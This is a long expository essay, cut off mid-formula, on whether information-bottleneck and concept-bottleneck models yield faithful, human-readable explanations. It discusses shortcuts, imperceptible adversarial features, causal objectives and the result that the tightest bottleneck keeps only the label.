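# Bottleneck models and explanation: what a compressed representation keeps, and whether it matches human concepts

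## What a bottleneck is and why it seems to explain

A bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that passes its input through a restricted intermediate stage before it produces a prediction. That stage cannot carry all the information in the input, so some of it never reaches the prediction. Engineers build such models to compress data, improve accuracy on new examples, and make predictions easier to explain. The last use rests on the hope that if only a little information gets through, a person can examine it and learn what the prediction depends on.

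The model has two parts. The encoder computes a set of intermediate values, the representation Z, from the input X. The predictor then estimates the target Y from Z alone. Y is whatever the designers want the model to predict or reconstruct.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) pointed out in *The information bottleneck method* that a transcript of speech is orders of magnitude smaller than the sound wave, yet loses nothing about the words and their meaning. Suppose a telephone company wants to know what each caller is asking for. X is the recording and Y is the request. The encoder turns the recording into a transcript, Z, and the predictor sorts transcripts into repairs, refunds and so on. The transcript keeps the words but omits the pitch of the voice, the accent and the dog barking in the background. A company that wanted to know who was calling would have to keep the voice instead, so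 what makes a good Z depends on the choice of Y.

### Measuring what gets through

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), is the uncertainty about Y before anyone has looked at anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits, because it is easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has none. One bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely options, two bits to a choice among four, five bits to a choice among 32. For a sense of scale, the French research centre CNRS, in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, reported that the syllables of 17 languages carry between 5 and 8 bits each, and that speakers of all of them convey about 39 bits per second. A standard digital telephone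 line spends 64,000 bits on the same second of sound. Much of that gap is redundancy, but some of it is the voice.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable when someone learns another:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Here H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about Z. For example, suppose X is the pair of results from tossing two fair coins, and the target Y is the result of the first coin. The table compares four possible representations.

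| Representation Z | Bits about the input, I(X;Z) | Bits about the target, I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 2 | 1 |
| First coin only | 1 | 1 |
| Number of heads | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second coin only | 1 | 0 |

The number of heads carries more information about the tosses than the first coin does, but half as much about the target. A count of zero or two determines how the first coin landed, but a count of one, which comes up half the time, leaves heads and tails equally likely for that coin.

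No row has more than 1 bit about the target, and none could. The data processing inequality states that if the encoder computes Z from X alone, with or without added randomness, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

The information X carries about Y is the sum of the information Z carries about Y and the information X would add for someone who already knew Z. In symbols, I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so Z can carry at most as much information about Y as X does. When the last term is zero, Z has kept all the information in the input about the target, and statisticians call it sufficient.

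The predictor computes its output from Z alone, so by the same inequality the output cannot carry more information about the input than Z does. A predictor that receives only the second coin cannot do better than chance at predicting the first.

An encoder cannot add information, but it can be useful by rearranging information as well as by dropping some. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted messages in code. The encrypted text has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could break the code, but a reader without the key can do nothing with it. Decryption adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes the message far easier to use. The paper therefore defines a version of mutual information that measures how much the best predictor in a fixed family improves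 when it receives the extra variable. Processing can raise this usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a representation holds a great deal of information about Y in a form so tangled that a simple predictor can extract little of it.

### Four ways to restrict a representation

The traditional way to create a bottleneck is to give the compressed representation, Z, few dimensions, so that it is a short list of numbers. The usual example is the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that if Z were as large as the input, the network could just copy the input, so designers make Z smaller and the network has to find a concise description.

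Designers can also let Z be any width and penalise the information it carries about X. Training then maximises I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), where a larger β means a tighter bottleneck.

A mask restricts the input directly. One module picks out some words in a text or regions of an image, and the predictor receives only those. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, built text classifiers this way, using snippets that made up 10% to 30% of the text, depending on the dataset.

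Finally, designers can label the units of Z with concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models in which each unit learns to match a property that people have already named, such as a bone spur in a knee x-ray.

### What an explanation has to do

An explanation of a prediction should be faithful to how the model made it, and a person should be able to understand it. It is easy to get one without the other. A printout of every number inside a network leaves nothing out, but it doesn't help anyone understand the prediction. If a second program generates an explanation afterwards, that explanation may be clear but unrelated to how the first program reached its answer.

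In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights appear with correct answers, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it.

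A faithful explanation reports what the prediction depends on. The most direct way to check one is to change the part of the model it mentions and observe the output. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, as their benchmark. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. Their analysis suggested that an internal feature for Texas became active as an intermediate step. When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer.

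Few explanations can be tested that well. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions they reach this way can vary across tasks and models. The thesis treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

Understanding also needs a separate test, because readers can feel convinced by an explanation they don't understand. A reasonable standard is that a person can say what each part of the explanation means and can use the explanation to work out what the model is likely to predict. Jain and colleagues ran a similar test in which they gave people only the snippets their system had extracted and asked them to classify the texts.

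### The argument

A bottleneck seems to provide both faithfulness and understanding. The reasoning for this has three premises, in which a concept, C, is a property that people recognise and name.

1. A bottleneck discards what the target does not need.
2. What it keeps is what matters for the prediction.
3. What it keeps falls into parts that match human concepts.

Conclusion: reading the bottleneck tells a person why the model predicted as it did.

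If the bottleneck kept unneeded material, a person reading it might spend time on irrelevant details. If what it kept did not matter for the prediction, the reading would be unfaithful to the model. If what it kept did not match human concepts, the reading might be accurate but mean nothing to the person.

A bottleneck would seem to discard what the target does not need, because room in Z is scarce and training rewards good predictions. Any bit used for the caller's accent is unavailable for the request. In the coin example, an encoder with room for one bit gets full marks for keeping the first coin and none for keeping the second. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to explanation in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. They add an information penalty to a layer of labelled concepts, arguing that it keeps out irrelevant details of the input, and expect the resulting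 concepts to be "concise and, thus, easier for a human to interpret".

The case for the second premise rests on how the model is wired. In a language model such as BERT, which reads a text in both directions, the internal vector for each word can mix in information from any other word. A high importance score at one position therefore does not show that the word there mattered, which is why Jain and colleagues consider heatmaps of such scores misleading. In their own design, the predictor receives only the snippet, so no other word can have contributed to the prediction, however complicated the predictor is. They call the result "faithful by construction". The data processing inequality gives a similar guarantee for every kind of bottleneck, because whatever the encoder dropped from Z cannot have influenced the prediction. This is a much stronger basis for an explanation than guessing afterward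 which of a million internal numbers were important.

The match with human concepts is the boldest of the three claims, but some evidence supports it. Human language is a code that works under tight limits, and it divides into pieces we can name. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that minimise the mutual information between the past and the future of a sequence, which is roughly how much the earlier part helps predict the later part. The codes broke messages into groups of nearly independent features, which correspond to words and phrases. Real languages also scored lower on this measure than artificial baselines, from their sound patterns up to their syntax. So at least one kind of limit on information produces familiar units. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a neural network's activations (the lists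 of numbers it computes on the way to an answer) from a few active units out of a large set, also provide evidence. Their training does not reward readable units, yet, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, the units often correspond to recognisable entities, syntactic patterns or behaviours. Where units don't match human concepts, designers can follow Koh and colleagues and supply the concepts themselves.

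Together, the three premises make the conclusion very appealing. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who wants to know why a model graded a knee as severely arthritic. She looks at the model's value for bone spurs, changes it, and sees whether the grade changes too.

Anthropic has since applied the idea to language models on a large scale. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short English description and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The bottleneck is text that anyone can read. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The researchers kept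 it readable by first training both copies on ordinary text summaries and penalising drift from that style.

The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is the conclusion of the argument.

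Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text can still misdescribe what the activation does. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned more generally that calling a model interpretable by design is a claim that needs the same tests as any explanation produced after the fact.

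## What the information bottleneck counts as relevant

The second premise of the argument is that a bottleneck keeps what matters for the prediction. Whether it does depends on how the training objective separates what matters from what doesn't. The information bottleneck method uses the target to separate them, because the penalty on I(X;Z) applies equally to every bit of information about the input. A feature is relevant to the extent that it helps predict the target in the data at hand, regardless of why it helps.

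### A target in place of a distortion measure

Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, called rate-distortion theory, predates the information bottleneck by decades. It finds the code that needs the fewest bits for a given average error. The user has to supply a distortion measure, d(x,z), which is a number for how bad it is to let the code z stand in for the input x. For photographs it might be the squared difference in brightness, averaged over the pixels. The best code then minimises

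β I(X;Z) + average d(x,z)

The choice of distortion measure, d, determines what the code keeps. If d is squared error in brightness, dimming a whole wall is a large error and erasing a hairline crack in it is a tiny one, but a building inspector would rank them the other way. Tishby and colleagues objected that people seldom know the right distortion measure, so picking one amounts to "an arbitrary feature selection".

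They instead asked the user for a target and for data showing how inputs and targets are related. The best code maximises the penalised objective introduced earlier, I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), so it keeps an extra bit about the input only if that bit adds more than β bits about the target. (The 1999 paper puts the multiplier on the other term, so its β is the reciprocal of this one.) If the inspector's target is whether a wall needs repair, the code keeps the crack and discards the lighting.

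A target is often easier to find than a distortion measure, because many datasets already contain one. Tishby and colleagues mention part-of-speech labels for a grammar checker and dictionary senses for a search engine. The user still decides what is relevant by choosing what to predict.

### Which inputs the solution merges

The best code has an exact form:

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−KL[p(y|x) || p(y|z)] / β) / N(x)

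The left side is the probability that the encoder gives input x the code z, and N(x) is a constant that makes these probabilities add up to one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of predictions stands in for another:

KL[p || q] = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the information bottleneck solution, it compares the prediction of y from the full input, p(y|x), with the prediction from the code alone, p(y|z).

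The encoder groups inputs by how similarly they predict the target, regardless of how similar they look. A small β magnifies the differences between predictions, so the encoder separates inputs even when their predictions differ only slightly. As β increases, these differences shrink and the encoder merges more inputs, until they all share one code.

The rate-distortion solution has the same form, with d(x,z) in place of the divergence. The divergence is therefore the information bottleneck's distortion measure. It follows from the joint distribution of X and Y, so nobody has to choose it.

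The formula is circular, because p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the encoder that they help to define:

p(z) = Σ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

where both sums run over the inputs. Tishby and colleagues start from a guess and recompute the three quantities in turn until they stop changing. They proved that this procedure converges, but not that it always reaches the same answer. Two runs on the same data can end in different codes, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to read off *the* relevant features.

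These equations use only how often an input occurs and what it predicts about Y. They don't account for what the input looks like, whether people have a word for the feature it shows, or whether that feature is related to the cause of Y.

### Four pictures

Suppose X is one of four equally likely pictures, each with a circle or a square on a green or yellow background. The target Y is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 with probability 0.9 for a circle and 0.1 for a square, whatever the background. X has an entropy of 2 bits and Y has an entropy of 1 bit. Seeing the picture leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Y, so I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits.

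| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 2 | 0.531 | 0.331 | −0.869 |
| Shape only | 1 | 0.531 | 0.431 | −0.169 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, keeping the background adds a penalty of 0.1 and no relevant information, so the code that drops it scores better than the code that keeps everything. At β = 0.7, the penalty for keeping even the shape is larger than the relevant information it adds, so the best code keeps nothing.

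The encoder can also record a feature with some errors, rather than keeping it exactly or dropping it. At β = 0.5, the best code records about 5% of circles as squares and about 5% of squares as circles. This code scores 0.059, while recording the shape exactly scores 0.031. Above β = 0.64, no code scores above zero.

The first two codes in the table are both sufficient, since I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient one carries less information about the input. Only the shape code is minimal. As β approaches zero, the best code approaches a minimal sufficient one. With a larger β, the best code loses some information about the target because it discards more information about the input.

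Suppose the four pictures stay the same but the labels change, so that Y is 1 with probability 0.9 on green backgrounds and 0.1 on yellow ones. At β = 0.1, a code that keeps only the background scores 0.431. A code that keeps only the shape scores −0.1, because it is penalized for storing a bit that doesn't help predict Y. Changing the labels alone has made the shape irrelevant, though it was previously the only relevant feature.

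Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a general result about what such codes discard. They define a nuisance, N, as something that affects the input but is independent of the target, so that I(Y;N) = 0. The background was a nuisance under the first set of labels. For any sufficient Z,

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

The right side of the bound is the information Z carries beyond what the target requires. Reducing it removes information about nuisances from Z without anyone having to list them first. When the labels contain little noise, the bound is nearly exact for at least one nuisance.

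This is a strong result in favour of bottlenecks, but it covers only features that are independent of the target. Suppose the shape agrees with the label in 90% of pictures, and the background agrees with it in 95% because of how the pictures were collected. Suppose also that the two disagree with the label independently of each other. The background is then no longer a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense.

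| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 1.584 | 0.829 | 0.670 | 0.354 |
| Background only | 1 | 0.714 | 0.614 | 0.414 |
| Shape only | 1 | 0.531 | 0.431 | 0.231 |

Of the three options, keeping both features is best at β = 0.1, and keeping only the background is best at β = 0.3. If the shape is what people care about, tightening this bottleneck discards it and keeps the background.

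### Training a bottleneck with a neural network

The 1999 procedure needs the probability of every input together with every target, which is easy to provide for four pictures but impractical for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced the two information terms with quantities that a neural network can compute from examples.

Their encoder is noisy. For each input, a network outputs the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution over possible codes, and Z is a random draw from that distribution. The noise limits how much Z can store about the input, because the distributions for similar inputs overlap and the predictor can't be sure which input it received. Without it, a single real number could in principle store a whole image in its decimal places. They write the draw as z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is noise from a fixed distribution,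 so that training can adjust the centre μ and the spread σ in the usual way.

Computing I(Z;Y) requires the true probabilities p(y|z), which nobody knows. A second network supplies its own predictions, q(y|z), and these give a lower bound:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average log q(y|z)

The bound holds because no predictions score better, on average, than the true probabilities. H(Y) is fixed by the data, so training can raise the bound only by improving the predictions.

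For I(X;Z), the difficult quantity is p(z), the overall distribution of codes across all inputs. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed bell curve, r(z), in its place. They call this the prior, and it gives an upper bound:

I(X;Z) ≤ average KL[p(z|x) || r(z)]

Training then minimises the average of

−log q(y|z) + β KL[p(z|x) || r(z)]

The first term is the ordinary loss for a classifier. The second is a penalty that grows as the distribution of representations for each input moves away from the prior. Since the method underestimates the information the representation keeps about the label and overestimates the information it keeps about the input, the trained model's true score is at least as good as the computed one.

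On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. When β rose above about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the bottleneck let through fewer than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. On ImageNet, a harder dataset of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers placed the bottleneck on top of features from an existing network. At β = 0.01 the model was 80.12% accurate and used about 45 bits per image. With no penalty it used more than 10,000 bits and was slightly less accurate, at 78.87%.

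So a model can discard almost everything in a representation without losing accuracy, which supports the first premise. It is less clear what the 45 bits describe. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits, and the accuracy figure doesn't show what the rest are for. Alemi and colleagues note that their method finds the irrelevant parts of an input automatically, whereas an earlier method required the user to specify them. But this also means the user loses the chance to object to what is ignored.

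### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not for the reason people have in mind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the locations.

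At least three rules fitted the data: location, shape, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network had no information penalty, but adding one would not have ruled out the location shortcut. Each of the three features determines the label, so a code that records only one of them gets the same score whichever one it is.

The same thing happens in medical imaging. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, lists classifiers that use chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. A drain is the treatment, so such a classifier is of little use for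 patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Shortcuts also occur outside imaging. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that AI agents trained by reinforcement learning picked up false associations between cues in a task and the tools they should use.

A network may lose the intended feature even when its objective rewards keeping both that feature and a shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network that could learn either a simple shortcut or a more complicated intended feature. It proves that under gradient descent, the standard training method, the shortcut competes with the intended feature and eventually suppresses it.

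The second premise depends on what the reader wants to know. If Z recorded the metal token and a doctor could read that, she would learn that the prediction rested on the hospital and that she should not trust it, so the bottleneck would have explained the model. She would go wrong only if she concluded that the token is a sign of pneumonia because the bottleneck kept it.

### Predictive features people cannot see

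That doctor could recognise a metal token, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found predictive features that people can't recognise. They started from adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause a model to make a mistake. They suspected that the changes altered real features of the data that people can't perceive, whereas most researchers had regarded the mistakes as glitches.

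To test this, they altered a photograph of, say, a dog very slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, then stored the picture with the label "cat". They did the same for a whole training set. To a person, every picture looked unaltered and therefore mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

The new network was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. If the alterations had been meaningless, the network should have learned nothing useful. In a stricter version, the researchers paired the classes systematically, so that every dog was labelled a cat, for example. The network still reached 43.7%, even though the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

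Unlike the metal token, these features predict the class of new, natural photographs from the same source, so they are fully relevant by the bottleneck's standard. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on them, nobody should expect explanations that are both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. A bottleneck that kept these features would satisfy the second premise and violate the third.

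Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular network rather than predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases, and their retraining experiment doesn't depend on how common they are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the imperceptible patterns are entangled with visible ones, so they may be easier to interpret than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could see them. Even if they would, that is little help to a person reading an explanation now.

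An information penalty seems to make a model depend less on tiny details. Alemi and colleagues attacked their ImageNet models with small changes designed to make them answer "soccer ball". The attack succeeded every time against the ordinary networks but on only 17 of 30 images against the bottleneck model, where it also needed much larger changes. All 30 attacks still changed the bottleneck model's answer. The noise in Z probably explains much of the improvement, since a small change to the input is easily lost in it. The mutual information terms do not distinguish between visible and invisible features.

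The most direct recent evidence comes from *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a study of the faint traces that cameras and image software leave in a photograph's pixels. The researchers recompressed every ImageNet training picture with one of 22 JPEG settings. In one version of the dataset, they chose the settings at random. In the others, they assigned each class a setting and applied it to a share of that class's pictures, which increased from one version to the next.

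When the settings were random, a simple classifier could barely guess them from the trained network's features. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, the features revealed the setting more clearly. Accuracy on ordinary photographs eventually fell, while accuracy on test pictures with the same class-by-class settings rose, so the network was using traces of the settings to recognise objects.

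The researchers also examined the network layer by layer. After normal training, the early layers picked up the JPEG setting and the deeper ones gradually lost it. After training on data that strongly linked the setting to the labels, the deeper layers made it easier to read. As in the four-picture example, but on a realistic scale, the network kept or discarded the same trace depending on whether the labels followed it.

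Such links also arise without tampering. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, pictures about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures about plots of land. A network learning to match images with captions can use focal length as a clue to the subject.

### How far better data go

A defender of the method can reply that all these failures come from the data or the target, and that the user chose both. This is mathematically correct. If someone collects new pictures in which each background appears equally often with every combination of shape and label, the background is a nuisance, and a minimal sufficient code drops it. A hospital could also change the target from "has pneumonia" to the outline of the affected part of the lung, since a metal token reveals very little about that outline.

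The reply also partly works in practice. Stojnić and colleagues drew three equal-sized subsets from LAION, with stronger, natural and weaker links between camera settings and subject. The network trained on the subset with the weakest links recognised objects best and was least affected by camera traces. In another experiment, they randomly changed colours, blurred images and removed colour during training on ImageNet. This raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

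Adding more data of the same kind makes estimates of the existing correlations more precise but doesn't remove those correlations. Geirhos and colleagues observed that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts. The larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, has a stronger link between JPEG settings and classes than the 1,000-class version, and networks trained on it are more sensitive to those settings.

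More data can even make things worse. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. The total has two parts:

bits to describe the model + number of examples × average bits per label

The compression here applies to the model, whereas the information bottleneck compresses each input. With few examples, the model's description makes up most of the total length, so a simple shortcut gives the shortest total. With enough examples, a complicated but more accurate rule gives a shorter total, because its accuracy shortens the description of the data by more than the rule's extra length.

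They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one set-up, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to the digit's shape when data were plentiful. In another, the images carried small watermarks that predicted the label very well but took many examples to memorise. These networks relied on shape at first and switched to the watermarks as the data grew. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More varied sources help with the first kind of switch, from a shortcut to the intended feature, because they make the shortcut less predictive, but they do not guarantee that a network will keep using the intended feature.

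Varying the data also requires someone to suspect the kind of problem first, though not every instance of it. Stojnić and colleagues found that training a correction against JPEG traces also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that current interpretability methods are poor at finding spurious correlations. Sparse autoencoders show promise when the false feature is simple, but often fail on data unlike their training data.

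Imperceptible features that predict the target are the hardest case, because collecting more natural photographs won't make them irrelevant. Ilyas and colleagues removed them by rebuilding each training image to contain mainly the features used by a model already trained to resist small changes. An ordinary network trained on these images was much harder to fool. But they first had to decide which changes to an image count as small, which is a judgement about which differences between inputs matter, much like the distortion measure that the information bottleneck was supposed to make unnecessary.

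### Replacing prediction with cause

Some researchers have changed the objective instead. To illustrate the problem, *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) uses the example of a drug trial in which healthier patients choose to take the drug. A standard bottleneck will keep information about the patients' health because health predicts recovery, even if the drug does nothing.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace I(Z;Y) with a measure of control. In the notation used here, their objective is to maximise

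I_c(Y | do(Z)) − β I(X;Z)

The first term is the drop in uncertainty about Y when someone sets Z rather than observing it. Since Z is a summary of X, setting Z means setting X to one of the inputs that Z summarizes and averaging over those inputs. An association with Y that comes entirely from a common cause contributes nothing to this term.

They tested the method on simulated mice with four possible mutations. Two of the mutations raised body mass, especially together, and a third weakened their joint effect. The fourth had no effect on mass, but it was more common in one strain than the other, and the strains differed in weight. With β set to zero, so that only control counted, the method found the correct summary in 95% of runs and ignored the fourth mutation. The standard information bottleneck failed whenever a common cause was present.

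The method requires the effects of interventions, or enough information about the common causes to calculate them. In the mouse example, the data included each animal's strain. All the tests used a handful of variables with a few values each, and Simoes and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) lists several related objectives. Some are meant to find features whose link to the target stays the same across data sources, so they require data from more than one source.

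Another problem is that, for many images, the target causes the features. Pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, but painting a shadow onto the X-ray does not give the patient pneumonia. If the target is the disease, I_c is therefore zero for both the shadow and the metal token. The causal objective makes sense if the target is instead a radiologist's reading of the image, because changing the pixels can change what she reports.

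## Why the tightest bottleneck keeps only the label

In the four-picture example, a circle had the label 1 only 90% of the time, so even seeing the picture perfectly left some doubt about Y. But in most classification datasets, each photograph appears once, with one label, so within the training data Y is a function of X, written Y = f(X). Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) proved in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that the best bottleneck Z is then a copy of the label.

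A copy of the label satisfies the first two premises of the argument. It contains only information needed to predict the target, and the prediction depends on all of it. But a person who reads it learns only what the model predicted. For example, a radiologist who asks why the model classified a knee as severely arthritic would learn only that the model classified it that way.

### The proof

By the data processing inequality, Z cannot carry more information about the label than it carries about the input, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z). It also cannot carry more information about the label than the label contains, so I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y). For any β between 0 and 1, these two facts give

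I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

Now let Z = Y. This code carries H(Y) bits about the label and, because the label is a function of the input, exactly H(Y) bits about the input. Its score is therefore H(Y) − βH(Y), which equals the bound, so no code can score higher for any β between 0 and 1.

Some codes can tie with it. To see which ones, it helps to write the score another way:

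I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) = (1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y)

The last term contains the surplus, I(X;Z|Y), which is the information Z carries about the input beyond the label. When Y = f(X), a code can carry the whole label with no surplus, so for β strictly between 0 and 1 every optimal code does. An optimal code can rename the labels, but each extra bit about why a label applies would lower the score by β.

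### Dogs, cars and bird species

Suppose X is a picture of a dog, a car, a cat or a bicycle, each equally likely. The target is whether the owner needs a licence, which local law requires only for dogs and cars.

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or no licence | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Which of the four things it is | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
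| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The best code groups dogs with cars and cats with bicycles. "It's a dog" would be a good explanation of the prediction for someone who knows the law, but the best code no longer distinguishes dogs from cars.

A finer target keeps more information, so a label for 200 equally common bird species carries log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. Koh and colleagues tested their concept bottleneck models on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers had marked each photograph for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Their marks were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. The researchers then dropped the concepts that applied to fewer than ten species, which left 112.

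The species therefore determines all 112 concepts, so a copy of the label contains all the information about them. But if Z is a number from 1 to 200, no part of it stands for black wings. To find out whether species 57 has them, a reader needs a table of species and their attributes, which Z does not contain.

A list of the 112 concepts would score as well as the label. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that each species has its own combination of concepts, so the list also identifies the species and carries the same 7.64 bits. The objective therefore does not steer training toward the readable list.

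The tie depends on the majority vote. Photographs of one species differ, for example because a branch hides a wing or males and females look different. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level concepts agree with the crowdworkers' marks for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. This variation between photographs is unnecessary once the species is known, so the best bottleneck discards it. Using the individual marks as Z would not be optimal. The best classifier Saralajew and colleagues trained on those marks alone identified 37.5% of species correctly, although some of its errors probably came from the crowdworkers' mistakes.

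### The trade-off curve

Gradually tightening the bottleneck may not produce progressively broader categories, such as breeds of dog merging into "dog" and then into "animal". The information bottleneck curve plots the highest achievable I(Z;Y) for each value of I(X;Z). When Y = f(X), the curve rises in a straight line, with one bit about the label for each bit about the input, until both equal H(Y). After that it is flat.

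A trivial code that reports the label with probability α, and otherwise reports nothing, reaches every point on the sloping part as α varies. It carries αH(Y) bits about the input and the same number about the label. For the birds, α = 0.5 gives 3.82 bits, and no code with 3.82 bits about the photograph carries more information about the species. Yet this code discards the whole label half the time and does not group similar birds together.

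Kolchinsky and colleagues draw three caveats from these results:

1. Varying β does not trace out the curve. Every β strictly between 0 and 1 gives the full label. At β = 1 all the points on the slope tie, and at β = 0 all the points on the flat part tie.
2. Every point on the curve has an uninteresting solution, so a code can be optimal without being a useful summary of the input.
3. If a network with several layers classifies every example correctly, its layers cannot trade prediction for compression. Each layer must carry the whole label, because later layers could not recover any part that was missing. Later layers can only discard more of everything else.

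The third caveat conflicts with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 proposal that later layers give up some prediction in exchange for compression. They demonstrated this on an artificial task with noisy labels.

Real labels contain mistakes, so Kolchinsky and colleagues also proved a version for labels that almost follow a fixed rule. Let ε be twice the share of examples whose label breaks the rule, and let

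γ = 3ε log₂(1/ε) + 5ε log₂(number of classes)

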